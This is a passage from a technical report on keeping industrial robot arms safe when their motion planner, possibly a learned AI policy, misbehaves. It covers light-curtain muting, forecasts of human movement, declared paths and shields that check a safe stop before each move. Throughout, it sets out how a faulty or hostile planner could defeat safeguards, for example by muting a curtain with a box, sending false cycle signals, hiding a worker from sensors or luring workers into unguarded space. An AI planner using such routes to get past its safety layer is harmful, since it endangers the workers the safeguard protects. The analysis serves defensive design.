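The softer safeguard performs much better with a normal planner, and it keeps its advantage as long as the planner exploits the weakness on fewer than about 8 of the 100 occasions. That seems safe to assume for a fixed program with years of testing behind it, but not for a planner that an attacker controls or a network that fails in the same way whenever a worker crouches.

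The 10% also understates the danger of the strict stop in one respect. In the survey, 63.3% of respondents named troubleshooting as a task for which people most often defeat safeguards, and people who are troubleshooting tend to be close to the machine. The bypass rate depends on the planner too. A planner that causes needless stops gives workers a reason to disable the safeguard that keeps stopping the arm, and the strict stop then fails without the planner overriding it.

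There are ways to reduce bypassing other than softening the safeguard. Respondents estimated that people defeated safeguards on 33% of machines in companies where managers tolerated bypassing, compared with 22.9% where managers did not. That is only a correlation, but 66.9% of respondents also named a clear commitment by management as an effective measure. Intelligent safeguards, which include controls that detect when somebody has defeated a safeguard, were named by 72.4%. A safety layer with such a control can check whether somebody has disabled the stop, rather than assume nobody has, and hold the arm still if they have.

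### Fewer stops without a looser bound

The comparison also leaves out designs that interrupt work less without trusting the planner, such as enforced slowing and automatic restart after a check of the whole space. Enforced slowing could also help with troubleshooting. DGUV notes that workers often need to watch the machine move to find a fault, and have an incentive to defeat the safeguard if the manufacturer hasn't provided a safe mode for doing this.

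For learned planners, Thumm and colleagues reduced the number of interventions by changing the policy's actions instead of relaxing the shield. Before the arm starts a move, their software checks whether any part of the move might trigger an intervention. If so, one version tries random alternatives until one passes, and the other looks for a safe target close to the one the policy chose. In the human-robot task, both versions cut interventions about tenfold, to around 0.25% of decisions. Performance did not drop with the random alternatives, but it dropped slightly with the nearby targets.

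The shield still checks every movement, including the replacements, as the arm carries it out. If the added software fails to find a good alternative, the arm stops more often, but the worker is no less protected.

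## Muting: suspending a safeguard during normal work

A palletising robot stacks boxes on a pallet inside a fenced cell, and a conveyor carries the full pallet out through an opening in the fence. Most injuries at such machines happen when people go inside, according to Operations Engineer's *Safeguarding palletisers in the workplace*, so a light curtain across the opening stops the robot when somebody walks in. Departing pallets would also break the curtain's beams and stop the robot, so muting automatically suspends the curtain's stop function while each pallet passes.

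Muting adds the assumption that something else keeps people out while the light curtain is off. Usually the pallet's load does this by filling the opening.

### How a pallet gets through the curtain

A common layout has four sensors along the conveyor, two on each side of the curtain. *Protecting Automated Loading and Unloading Points* (Dietrich, Soranno and colleagues, 2017), a white paper from the sensor maker SICK, recommends placing the two inner sensors less than 200 mm from the curtain. The distance between the two outermost sensors should be more than 500 mm, so that one person's body can't keep the muting going, but less than the length of the load.

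Suppose the load is 1.2 m long and moves at 0.2 m/s. Sensors A and B are inside the cell, 0.45 m and 0.15 m from the curtain, and sensors C and D are outside, at 0.15 m and 0.5 m.

1. The front of the load reaches A, then B 1.5 seconds later. Muting starts, with the load 0.15 m short of the curtain.
2. The load passes through the curtain and reaches C and D before its rear end has left A.
3. The rear end clears A, B, the curtain and finally C. Muting ends, with the load 0.15 m beyond the curtain.

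The curtain is off for 7.5 seconds. A person has little room to slip in ahead of the load or behind it.

ABB's *AC500-S safety user manual* quotes IEC 61496-1, the standard for the curtain, as requiring at least two independent, hard-wired signals to start muting. The signals must arrive in the right order or with the right timing. At least two independent signals must also be able to end muting, which stops as soon as the first of them changes. Muting can't start after the curtain has triggered a stop, so a planner can't use muting to cancel the stop.

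IEC 62046 covers how to install such devices. An early edition, quoted in ABB's *SF_MutingPar_2Sensor* (2020), explains that the muting signals need to be independent because no single fault should be able to cause muting. The 2018 edition still requires two independent signals and also calls for protection against foreseeable misuse, according to SICK's *Safe material flow* (2023). The second edition, published in July 2026, updates the muting requirements again.

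Two time limits apply. Dietrich and colleagues allow at most four seconds between the first sensor and the second. The other limit covers the whole passage and should be only as long as the material needs. In the example, the load takes 9 seconds from reaching A to clearing C, so a 10-second limit would be reasonable. However, ABB's software accepts any value up to 120 minutes, and a limit that long would hardly restrict anything.

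The standards also require other means of protection during muting. If the load serves as the barrier, any gap beside it must be too narrow for a person. *Muting in practice* (von Pfeil, 2026) gives the permitted gap as 200 mm and reports that real gaps are often much wider, for example when a pallet is only partly loaded. Monitored swing doors can close these gaps. If people could still reach the hazard during muting, Dietrich and colleagues say the machine must safely shut down the hazardous motion while the material passes.

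### Blanking, override and defeat

Blanking makes a curtain ignore selected beams while the others stay active. This lets small objects of a known size through, but the curtain then detects a person only after a larger part of the body has entered. In an example from Dietrich and colleagues, blanking a 45 mm strip of a fine-resolution curtain increases its required distance from the hazard from 800 mm to 1,650 mm. A blanked curtain still provides a bound if the integrator allows that extra distance.

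An override is a manual command used after a muting fault has left a pallet stuck in the light curtain. *Light curtain options for high efficiency pallet handling* specifies a key-operated switch, placed where the operator can see the whole hazardous area. Someone therefore has to look at the area before the conveyor moves, whereas muting happens without anyone checking.

People can defeat a light curtain by creating the muting condition on purpose. Some plants trigger muting from the pallet because the sensors can't reliably detect a mesh container on top of it. Von Pfeil explains that this is not allowed because anyone could push an empty pallet into the opening and switch the curtain off. A lamp that signals muting can also encourage misuse, because it shows people when they could walk in. According to SICK, under IEC 62046 designers should consider this risk before fitting one.

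### Who can start the muting

During muting, the curtain places no limit on what can happen to somebody who walks through. Let m(t) be true when the curtain is muted, and b(t) be true when something else is protecting people at the opening. The planner-independent bound survives only if, for every planner command and at every time t,

$$m(t)\Rightarrow b(t)$$

Muting sensors measure b only indirectly. They detect an object in certain places, and the integrator infers that the object is a load large enough to block the opening. The bound therefore depends on whether the planner can make that inference wrong without the safety layer stopping the robot in time.

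**Independent sensors on the material flow.** The planner has no connection to these sensors, but it could trigger them by having the robot arm set a tall box down across A and B, touching A first. This would start the muting with no pallet in the opening, and a worker could then walk in without tripping the curtain. The safety layer would stop the arm when the 10-second limit expired. If the arm removed the box earlier, ABB's software would treat that as a wrong sequence and also stop the arm. Either stop could come too late, since the worker covers 1.5 m in about a second and the arm in the illustrative cell reaches full speed in 0.3 seconds.

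Another layout is easier to exploit. It has only two sensors, and their beams cross just inside the curtain, so a person coming from outside trips the curtain before reaching the crossing point. The robot is already inside, so it can mute the curtain by breaking both beams at once with a box or its own arm. Muting ends normally when the robot withdraws, but a worker who walked in meanwhile is already past the curtain.

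These layouts guard against manipulation by people outside the cell, but a misbehaving planner acts from inside. The integrator can move the muting beams out of the robot's reach, or set a safety-rated boundary that neither the arm nor its load can cross. The planner could still build a narrow stack that breaks the beams and leaves a wide gap beside it. Swing doors would close the gap, and some proximity sensors can check the width of the load before muting starts. With the beams out of reach and the gaps closed, the planner can start muting only by sending out a load that blocks the opening.

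An enable signal from the ordinary controller does no harm in this design, because it is only an extra condition for muting alongside the sensors. ABB recommends one to make manipulation harder. A planner that withholds the signal causes a needless stop. If the planner sends it all the time, the extra condition has no effect, but the sensors must still detect a load.

**A cycle signal from the robot program.** Some systems save space by replacing the muting sensors with a control signal. In the version von Pfeil describes, the process controller signals shortly before a load reaches the light curtain. If something breaks the curtain within the next four seconds, the curtain treats it as the expected load and doesn't stop the machine. SICK sells a certified system that also combines one controller signal with the curtain's own signal.

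Neither signal distinguishes a load from a person. The method is safe because the controller sends its signal only when a load is less than 200 mm from the curtain, which leaves no room for a person to enter ahead of it. If the signal comes from a program that the planner can change, the planner can send it when the conveyor is empty. A worker who then walks into the curtain triggers the second signal.

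The planner doesn't need precise timing for this. At 1.6 m/s, a worker anywhere within 6.4 m of the curtain can reach it within four seconds. Even a faulty planner that sent the signal at random once a minute would mute the curtain for one walk-in in 15. The safety layer detects nothing wrong, because the signals arrive in the correct order. The bound holds only if the signal comes from a controller that tracks the load on the conveyor and that the planner can't command or reprogram.

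**A request from the planner.** The third design lets the planner request muting whenever its task requires it, which is attractive if a learned planner handles loads that vary in size and timing. If the safety layer grants every request without checking it, m is true whenever the planner requests muting, and there is no bound. Sending the request over two wires doesn't help, because both signals come from the same software. Dietrich and colleagues rule out muting that depends on a single electrical signal or entirely on software signals. A request is acceptable only if the safety layer first verifies the replacement protection itself. The request then has no more authority than an enable signal.

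### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes two design decisions that held back emergency braking.

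Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritise commands if both systems tried to brake.

The second decision, which concerned false alarms, was to suppress hard braking for one second after Uber's software detected an emergency that called for it. The delay was meant to allow time to check the hazard or for the human operator to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the software would only sound an alert and slow the car gradually.

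The software first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object and discarded her earlier positions each time. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but the delay used up one second of that time, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its emergency braking would have started 1.4 seconds before impact, avoiding the collision in 17 variations and reducing the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Removing only the one-second delay would probably have achieved much less, because Uber's software also let deceleration increase by no more than 5 m/s² each second. Based on the recorded speeds, if the car had begun braking at that rate as soon as the software recognised the emergency, it would still have hit her at roughly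 35 mph.

Switching off Volvo's system resembles muting. The system was suspended whenever the software was driving, so it was unavailable for the software errors it might have corrected. The operator's attention was the replacement protection, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. In the notation above, m was true whenever the software drove, and b was false for about a third of that time. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the software as the probable cause, with Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

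The comparison with factory muting has limits. Factory muting lasts for seconds while a particular object passes, and a physical barrier normally replaces the muted safeguard. Volvo's braking also never offered a bound that held regardless of what the planner did. It was designed to avoid or soften collisions with pedestrians at up to 43 mph, and the car had been travelling slightly faster than that. Uber also had a safety reason to worry about false alarms, because needless hard braking on a public road can cause a rear-end collision, while a needless stop in a fenced cell mostly loses production.

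The one-second delay was part of the driving software, so it doesn't correspond to muting. The equivalent in a robot cell would be a planner that waits before steering around a worker, and a separate safety layer would still stop the arm. The delay was so dangerous in Tempe because Uber had also switched off the independent system.

Uber later showed that it hadn't needed to turn off Volvo's system. It moved its radars to another frequency, worked with Volvo to set priorities for braking commands, and left Volvo's system on while its own software drove. It also removed the delay and reported no increase in false alarms, although by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

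### Letting material through with the safeguard on

Factories can also avoid switching the safeguard off by passing small parts through a tunnel that is too narrow and too long for anyone to reach the hazard. According to Dietrich and colleagues, an opening 40 to 120 mm across must be at least 850 mm from the hazard. No command can change the tunnel's size, but a full pallet won't fit through it, and an opening larger than 550 mm would also let a person through.

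Some light curtains recognise the shape of what is passing through. SICK makes one that checks the number, width and spacing of objects, and another that recognises boxes by their rectangular outline. Beams that the object doesn't block stay active, so the second type can detect somebody reaching over a box. The planner can choose which box to send, but it can't turn off the remaining beams. The integrator still has to limit the gaps beside a large load, because the beams in an upright curtain run across the whole opening, and a person crouching beside a tall box might block only beams that the box already blocks.

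Laser scanners mounted upright can cover those gaps. Von Pfeil recommends using two scanners to form a vertical field across the opening, with sensors that measure the position and width of the goods. The safety system mutes the field only where the goods will pass, so a person walking beside the goods still triggers a stop. The measurements have to come from the safety layer, because a planner that could select the muted area from a list could choose the widest one for a narrow load.

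If none of these suits the cell, the safety layer can hold the robot still during muting. It verifies that the arm has stopped, suspends the curtain, and triggers a stop if the arm moves before the curtain is active again. The planner may then request muting any number of times, because the arm can't strike anyone who walks in while the curtain is off. If the robot in the example takes five minutes to fill a pallet, holding it still for 7.5 seconds adds 2.5% to the cycle.

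Stopping the arm protects a worker only until it restarts. Somebody may have come in beside the pallet, so restarting requires either a check that the whole space is empty or a manual reset, as it does after any unguarded entry. A manual reset after every pallet would probably reduce throughput by far more than 2.5%, so a busy cell needs sensors that cover the whole space.

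## Safeguards that anticipate how people and robots will move

Even a sensor that covers the whole space stops the arm for people who were never going to come near it. Designers try to avoid those stops by predicting movement. The safety layer can forecast a person's next movement and keep the arm running if the forecast leaves enough distance between them. An engineer can record where people usually stand and size the protective field to match. Or the planner can declare the arm's path in advance, so that the safety layer guards only the space around that path instead of everything within the arm's reach.

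### Forecasting a person's next movement

The separation formula normally assumes that a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s. Suppose a camera system predicts that a worker leaning over a bench will approach at no more than 0.5 m/s. The arm in the illustrative cell needs 0.5 s to react and stop from 1.5 m/s, so the distance allowed for the worker's movement falls from 0.8 m to 0.25 m. The protective field shrinks by 0.55 m, from 1.525 m to 0.975 m.

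If the worker lunges at 1.6 m/s instead, the field is too short by that 0.55 m. Even if the whole margin counts as free space, the worker and the arm collide about 0.13 s after braking begins, with the arm still moving at nearly 0.9 m/s. Detecting the lunge doesn't prevent the collision, because the field is now too small for the arm to stop in time.

Measuring the worker's speed has the same weakness as predicting it. A worker correctly measured at 0.5 m/s can be moving at 1.6 m/s a step later. The arm can also accelerate after a correct reading, but it has a drive function that can enforce the lower speed, and the worker does not.

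### What a 99% guarantee promises

Researchers often attach a margin of error to such forecasts by conformal prediction, a statistical method that works with any forecaster, including a neural network. The engineer runs the forecaster on recorded approaches that it did not see in training, and notes how far each person ended up from the forecast position. With N recordings and a permitted miss rate α, the margin is the k-th smallest of those errors, where

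$$k=\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

With 999 recordings and a 99% target, the radius is the 990th smallest error. The safety layer draws a region of that radius around each new forecast, and the person has at least a 99% chance of being inside it.

At 1,000 approaches a day, a 99% guarantee leaves about 10 outside the region. Most of these misses won't hurt anyone, because the arm is elsewhere or moving away. But 10 misses in an eight-hour shift is 1.25 an hour, and performance level d allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. To meet that limit, something other than the guarantee would have to make all but about one in 1.25 million misses harmless.

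The 99% is also an average over all approaches. A forecaster can meet the target and still miss every worker who crouches, as long as crouching workers make up less than 1% of the recordings. A planner that drops parts on the floor would make workers crouch more often.

That would violate exchangeability, the method's requirement that the new approach be statistically interchangeable with the recorded ones. If people in the working cell move differently from people in the recordings, the 99% figure no longer applies.

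### Learned forecasts and learned detection

In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) aimed for 99.99%. Their system estimates a person's pose from camera images, and a neural network uses the last two seconds of poses to forecast the positions of 13 joints over the next 0.4 s. Conformal prediction puts a sphere around each forecast position. A shield then lets the arm continue only if it can stop without entering the space the person might occupy.

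They compared these regions with a conventional model, which assumes every part of the body can move at 2.0 m/s in any direction. They also tried a stricter calibration that uses one margin for the whole forecast instead of a separate one for each joint and moment.

| Method | Median volume (m³) | Joint positions outside the region | Forecasts with at least one miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 2.0 m/s | 0.686 | 0.0005% | 0.29% |
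| Separate margins | 0.090 | 0.016% | 1.3% |
| One margin | 0.413 | 0.0001% | 0.046% |

With separate margins, the median region is 7.6 times smaller than the conventional one, but joints fall outside the regions 32 times as often. The miss rate of 0.016% exceeds the 0.01% that the calibration was meant to allow. The calibration recordings came from one person and the test recordings from another, which may be enough to explain the gap. The single margin does better than the conventional model on both measures in the table, but its largest regions are about twice the size, so the arm would probably stop more often when the forecast is uncertain.

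These figures do not cover very fast lunges, because the researchers removed any test recordings in which a body part moved faster than 2.0 m/s. The conventional model's few misses must therefore come from errors in the camera's estimate of the person's starting position.

To estimate how often a miss would lead to contact, Thumm and colleagues replayed the failed forecasts 265 billion times, placing the person at random positions around a robot following a pre-recorded pick-and-place path. Four replays ended in a contact that the shield would have permitted. From this they calculated, with 99.999% confidence, at most 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, just inside the limit for performance level d. They note that meeting this limit is necessary but not sufficient for that level, partly because their system has only one channel.

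The result depends on the robot's path being unrelated to the person's position. The study's formula uses 900,000 safety checks an hour, so a 1.3% miss rate means that at least one joint is outside its sphere in about 11,700 checks an hour. In the simulation, almost none of those misses mattered. If a planner steered close enough to people that one miss in a million ended in contact, there would be a contact about every 85 hours. The calculated rate therefore applies only to one robot program among people who move like those in the recordings, and it isn't an upper bound for other planners.

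The system also has a monitor for unfamiliar images and poses. When the monitor rejects an input, the software reuses its earlier forecast. This reduced interruptions by 24%, but the calibration doesn't cover reused forecasts. In the main test, the monitor filtered out only 2 of 436 failed forecasts; the rest came from inputs it treated as familiar. In trials with a real arm, the robot always stopped before the operator could reach it.

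Better detection can save time without any forecast of human movement. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* tested four kinds of neural network that locate a person, or individual body parts, in depth-camera images. A robot tightened three screws on an engine block while a worker did other jobs on it. Whenever the worker came too close, the robot slowed to a speed at which contact would be tolerable. The formula for the separation distance kept the usual assumption that people approach at 1.6 m/s, or 2.0 m/s within half a metre. Over ten runs per method, the best network shortened the cycle by more than 15% compared with a laser scanner.

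This saving depends on the network detecting the worker. One of the four methods failed to detect people in certain poses, and the study involved a single subject. The allowance for position error was the average error plus the standard deviation, so some errors could exceed it. A planner could also make detection fail by having the robot hold a large part in front of the camera. The safety layer would then have to treat the hidden space as occupied, but it can't tell that the space is hidden if the network reports only "no person found".

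An earlier proposal, *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, also relies on a classifier. It would use thermal cameras to tell people from driverless vehicles, and let vehicles come closer before the robot slows. Clothing, helmets and masks weaken the heat signal, and if the system misclassifies a worker as a vehicle, the robot applies only the smaller distance meant for vehicles.

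### When the planner changes how people behave

People adjust their movements to what they see a robot doing. *Improving Efficiency of Human-Robot Coexistence while Guaranteeing Safety*, by Pereira, Baumann and colleagues, describes a user study in which subjects fetched puzzle pieces from around the base of a moving arm. One subject said that when they saw the robot move to one side, they would try to take pieces from the other. Recordings of that person's reaches would therefore have been different if the arm had moved differently.

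Binny (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, calls this an endogenous distribution shift, in which the robot changes its behaviour to suit the forecast, people respond, and the forecast no longer fits. Calibration can also go out of date for reasons unrelated to the planner, such as changes in traffic density or visibility (*When Environments Shift*, 2026).

In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) simulated a car and a pedestrian who veered away from it, using a forecaster that ignored the pedestrian's reaction. A safety margin calibrated just once, with a target of 90%, covered the pedestrian's real path almost 0% of the time. That margin was about 0.54 in the simulation's units, whereas a valid one settled near 0.78. The guarantee was therefore worthless, though a pedestrian who leaves the forecast region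 won't necessarily be hit, especially one programmed to move away from the car.

Their remedy is to recalibrate after every change of policy and to enlarge the margin before the next change takes effect. If q is the margin calibrated under the old policy, π, the new margin must be at least

$$r_{new}\ \ge\ q+\beta\,\lVert \pi_{new}-\pi\rVert$$

where the last factor measures how much the robot's commands will change and β limits how strongly people can react to such a change. In the simulation, this kept coverage at the target while the margin shrank from its cautious starting value.

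The shift is sometimes small. In a second simulation, with small drones, no test run had a collision under any calibration rule tested. The other drones had learned to avoid collisions among themselves and reacted little to the change in policy.

The remedy requires knowing the new policy before the robot uses it, but a faulty or subverted planner changes its policy without warning. However, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues start from a margin that can be large enough for any policy the robot is permitted to follow. A safety layer that kept this starting margin would not depend on which policy the planner chose, but it would lose the gain from shrinking the margin.

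Tests on recorded people can't reveal the problem, because the recorded movements stay the same whatever the robot does. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) compared two controllers working beside the same pre-recorded person in a 15,000-second simulation. The controller with the separation rule built into its motion completed 789 laps of a task and reached about 93% of its waypoints. The one that only scaled its speed completed 41 laps and reached all its waypoints.

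### Forecasts that leave the safety layer alone

If only the planner uses a forecast, the bound needs no extra assumptions. In *Spatio-Temporal Avoidance of Predicted Occupancy in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023), the planner predicts where the person will be and how much the separation rule would slow the arm there, then chooses a path that should take less time. A separate safety controller still enforces the speed limit using the actual distance. If the person does something else, the robot loses time because it slows down or stops.

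Faroni, Spanò and colleagues (2025), in *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration*, trained networks to predict how much the safeguard will slow the robot, so that a factory can estimate cycle times and schedule jobs. After 1,000 simulated runs of a box-moving task, the typical error was about 2% of nominal speed, rising to 4 or 5% when the measurements of the person's position had 5 cm of noise. They also tried the method in a real packing cell. A hostile planner could use such a model to learn where the safeguard reacts, but a bound that doesn't depend on the planner already allows for that.

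### Sizing a field from where people stand

Bajrami and colleagues at the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA used records of human behaviour to choose between protective fields. They mounted a depth camera in each of two working production cells. Over several shifts, software tracked people's skeletons, projected their positions onto the floor plan and built a heatmap of where they spent their time. It also labelled each person as working at the cell or passing through.

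In both cells, people mostly stood in a compact area in front of the fixture and rarely entered large parts of the safety zone. A big field lets the robot run fast, but passers-by keep stopping it. A small field causes fewer stops but requires a lower top speed. For each candidate field j, the method calculates the highest speed v_j that the separation formula permits, replays the recorded movements and counts the stops that the field would have caused. It then recommends the field that minimises

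$$c_s\,\hat\lambda_j+c_p\left(1-\frac{v_j}{v_{nom}}\right)$$

where λ̂_j is the stop rate, c_s the time lost per stop, v_nom the nominal speed and c_p the cost of running below it.

The illustrative cell shows the trade-off between the two losses, assuming each stop loses 10 s, c_p is 1,200 s per hour, and the stop counts are those in the table.

| Field (m) | Top speed (m/s) | Stops per hour | Lost to stops (s/h) | Lost to lower speed (s/h) | Total (s/h) |
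|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.744 | 1.76 | 40 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| 1.435 | 1.39 | 12 | 120 | 252 | 372 |
| 1.200 | 1.08 | 6 | 60 | 464 | 524 |

With these invented stop counts, the middle field is the best choice. For the real cell that the study describes in detail, the method produced the proposed cut mentioned earlier, from 1.744 m to 1.435 m, or about 17%. The researchers call this figure and the 9% rise in productivity indicative, since the study covered only two cells, and confidentiality agreements prevent them from publishing the full data.

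The bound still holds when behavioural data is used this way, because every candidate field satisfies the separation formula at its own top speed, with people still assumed to walk at 1.6 m/s. The heatmap is only used to choose among fields that are all large enough. If people crowd into a previously empty area, the robot stops more often, but it still stops in time. A planner that lured people around the cell during the recording could skew the recommendation and leave the plant with a less productive field.

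This holds only if the safety layer enforces the new top speed. The engineer also has to check the chosen field against validated stopping data, because the optimiser uses an estimated relation between speed and distance.

The output is advisory. A safety engineer reviews the proposal, updates the risk assessment and puts the field through the usual acceptance procedure. The camera doesn't control the robot and isn't part of the safety circuit, so a tracking error can make the advice worse without making the installed safeguard less safe. The companies would not otherwise have allowed the camera into a working cell. If the field were adjusted during operation, tracking errors could affect the safeguard itself, and Bajrami and colleagues expect the tracking would then need a safety rating.

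An engineer with a heatmap might also be tempted to trim the field where people rarely go, without slowing the robot to compensate. The field would then be sized for people's usual movements instead of the worst case. A worker who stepped into the trimmed area would be unprotected, and a planner could draw someone there by dropping a part.

Bajrami and colleagues found no test customers for even the sound version beyond the two companies, which were reluctant to modify a safety concept that had already passed acceptance. They conclude that such a method would work best before a cell is commissioned.

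### Declared paths

The separation formula includes distance for an arm that heads straight for the worker. If the planner declares a path along the conveyor that never brings the arm closer to the worker's bench, the safety layer needs only 0.8 m for the worker's walk and 0.2 m for the margin. The required distance falls from 1.525 m to 1.0 m.

If nothing enforces the declaration, a misbehaving planner can declare the conveyor path and swing the arm at the bench. At 1.5 m/s, the arm travels 0.525 m before it stops, exactly the distance the declaration saved.

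The safety layer can enforce the path by monitoring the arm and stopping it when it strays, but the monitor has to be fast. Suppose it tolerates a deviation of 2 cm, and the planner accelerates the arm sideways at 5 m/s². With the usual reaction time of 0.2 s, the arm ends up 42 cm off the path before it halts. If the monitor reacts in 0.01 s, the arm strays only 5 cm. The guarded zone has to include this overshoot, so a slow monitor removes most of the benefit. The zone must also allow for the longest part the gripper could hold.

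In the design by Pereira and colleagues, the safety layer takes a desired path and moves the arm along it. It checks each short piece of the path together with a braking motion, and executes only what has passed the check. Braking slows the arm but keeps it on the path. The check covers any movement by the person at up to 2.0 m/s, not only likely movements.

They compared this method with a fixed zone around the robot's whole workspace, which stopped the arm whenever somebody entered. Over 12 trials on three days, 15 subjects worked with the path-based method and 13 with the fixed zone. The robot's median idle time was 36% lower with the path-based method (36.2 s) than with the fixed zone (56.6 s). People took about as long to finish the puzzle either way. The experiment used a motion-capture system with markers on the subjects' bodies and a total delay of 12 ms, and a factory camera would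 probably need larger margins. After all the trials, subjects in the fixed-zone group felt safer, perhaps because their robot stopped earlier and farther away.

The planner in *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* can revise its path at least five times a second, so a declared path might stay valid for only 0.2 s, but the illustrative arm needs 0.5 s to stop. The safety layer therefore has to keep the arm on the old path, or brake along it, until it has checked the new one. If the planner could switch paths before that check, its declared path would not constrain it.

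### The 1.6 m/s figure is also an assumption about behaviour

Someone who favours forecasts could rightly object that the conventional formula also makes a prediction, about how fast people approach. The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 describes its approach speeds as proven in practical experience, but warns that other kinds of approach may be faster, and it excludes running, jumping and falling from its scope. People can still run at a robot or trip and fall towards it. Somebody running at 3 m/s covers 1.5 m while the illustrative arm stops, which is 0.7 m more than the field allows for.

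A calibrated forecast even has an advantage here, because its miss rate has been measured. It could well be the better-founded assumption when the planner is well behaved and the cell resembles the recordings.

A safeguard protects better against a misbehaving planner when the planner can't easily make the safeguard's assumptions false. The planner can make a worker exceed a forecast of 0.5 m/s just by letting a part slip, so that the worker reaches for it at an ordinary speed. It has much less influence over whether somebody exceeds 1.6 m/s, which takes something more drastic, such as startling them or leaving a part where they trip over it. The 1.6 m/s figure also doesn't come from recordings made beside one particular planner, so replacing or retraining the planner doesn't invalidate it.

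An integrator who expects people to run through the area can assume a higher speed. At 3 m/s, the field in the illustrative cell grows from 1.525 m to 2.225 m.

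## Shields that check a safe stop before every move

A planner that revises its path five times a second can still work safely beside people if the arm never starts a movement it might not be able to stop in time. A shield enforces this rule on every command. Pereira and colleagues' path-based method worked this way, and later designs apply the same rule to learned planners.

### One short step and a full stop

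Thumm and Althoff use two kinds of trajectory. The intended trajectory leads towards the planner's latest goal, and the failsafe trajectory brakes the robot to a standstill along the same path. The planner might choose a new goal 5 times a second, while the shield runs 250 times a second. In simplified form, each cycle of the shield goes as follows.

1. The shield computes a path towards the planner's goal, within set limits on speed, acceleration and jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes).
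2. It takes the next short step of that path and adds a braking motion, starting from the position and speed the arm would have at the end of the step.
3. It computes all the space the arm could sweep, and all the space a person could reach, until the arm stands still.
4. If the two never overlap, the arm executes the step and the shield stores the new braking motion.
5. If they could overlap at any moment, the shield rejects the step and the arm follows the last braking motion that passed the check.

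The arm doesn't have to finish braking. If the worker steps back while the arm is slowing down, the next proposal may pass the check and the arm speeds up again. Normal motion uses gentle limits on acceleration and jerk, but braking uses the highest values the manufacturer permits, which keeps stops short.

Suppose a misbehaving planner commands a swing at a worker. If the worker is far enough away for the arm to stop in time, the arm starts the swing. It brakes as soon as a safe stop could no longer be guaranteed after one more step.

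### Computing the reachable sets

Computing a reachable set exactly is usually impossible, so the shield computes a larger set that is sure to contain it. The larger set may include places a hand couldn't reach. The shield encloses each link of the robot's arm and each part of the person's body in a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends, because a computer can quickly check whether two capsules overlap.

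In the simplest model, suppose the sensors locate a hand with an error of at most δ, and the reading is already τ seconds old. After a further t seconds, the hand must be within

$$r(t)=\delta+v_h(\tau+t)$$

of its measured position, where v_h is the highest speed the shield allows for.

The illustrative cell would need less separation with a better sensor, which has an error of 2 cm and a delay of 20 ms, and a shield that needs two 4 ms cycles before the arm can begin to brake. Braking from 1.5 m/s takes 0.3 s. By the time the arm stops, a hand moving at 1.6 m/s could be 0.545 m from its measured position, and the arm will have travelled 0.237 m. If they head straight for each other, the arm therefore needs 0.78 m of separation instead of 1.525 m. If the arm's path brings it no closer to the hand, 0.545 m is enough. At an arm speed of 0.5 m/s, these two separations shrink to about 0.25 m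 and 0.22 m.

Most of the saving comes from faster and more precise sensing. A shield can also handle missing measurements without a separate rule. If the planner moves the arm so that it hides the worker's hand from the sensor for half a second, the hand's reachable set grows by another 0.8 m and the arm brakes. This works only if the software keeps expanding the set instead of treating the hand as fixed at its last measured position.

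### Why the argument covers every planner

The claim, proved by induction, is that at the start of every cycle the shield has a braking motion that the arm can complete without touching anyone while moving.

This is true at the start, when the arm is standing still and its braking motion is simply to stay there. Now suppose it is true at the start of some cycle. Let O_r(t) be the space the arm could occupy at time t, O_h(t) the space the person could occupy, and T the time at which the arm would come to rest. The shield accepts the planner's next step only if

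$$O_r(t)\cap O_h(t)=\varnothing\quad\text{for all } t\in[0,T]$$

If the step passes, the arm executes it and keeps the attached braking motion for the next cycle. If the step fails, the arm executes the next part of the braking motion that was checked earlier. The rest of that motion is still safe because the earlier check covered everything the person could do until the arm stopped. Either way, the arm starts the next cycle with a safe braking motion available.

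The planner's command determines only which step the shield checks. If a hostile command fails the check, or no command arrives, the arm brakes. Hu, Nakamura and Fisac (2021) prove a more general version in *SHARP* and apply it to simulated cars. If some fallback can keep a system within a safe set whatever people do, then a shield that switches to the fallback in time keeps the system there under any planner.

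This also fixes the problem of the arm that accelerated from 0.5 to 1.5 m/s after an accurate speed reading. The shield checks the speed the arm will have after the step, and the motors receive only motions that passed the check.

### Assumptions that the planner can still affect

*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* lists three key assumptions: sensors measure the person's pose with bounded error and delay, no part of the body approaches the robot faster than 1.6 m/s, and the arm follows its planned trajectory with bounded error.

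The third assumption, like the stopping distance, depends on what the planner makes the arm lift, so the error bound must cover the heaviest load the gripper can hold. Thumm and Althoff's earlier shield assumed that the arm follows its trajectory exactly, which no real arm does.

The shape of the load matters too, because a long tube can stick out of the capsule around the gripper. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026), a filter described below, treats whatever the gripper holds as an extension of the arm's last link and encloses it in a bounding volume. This protects people only if the object fits inside that volume.

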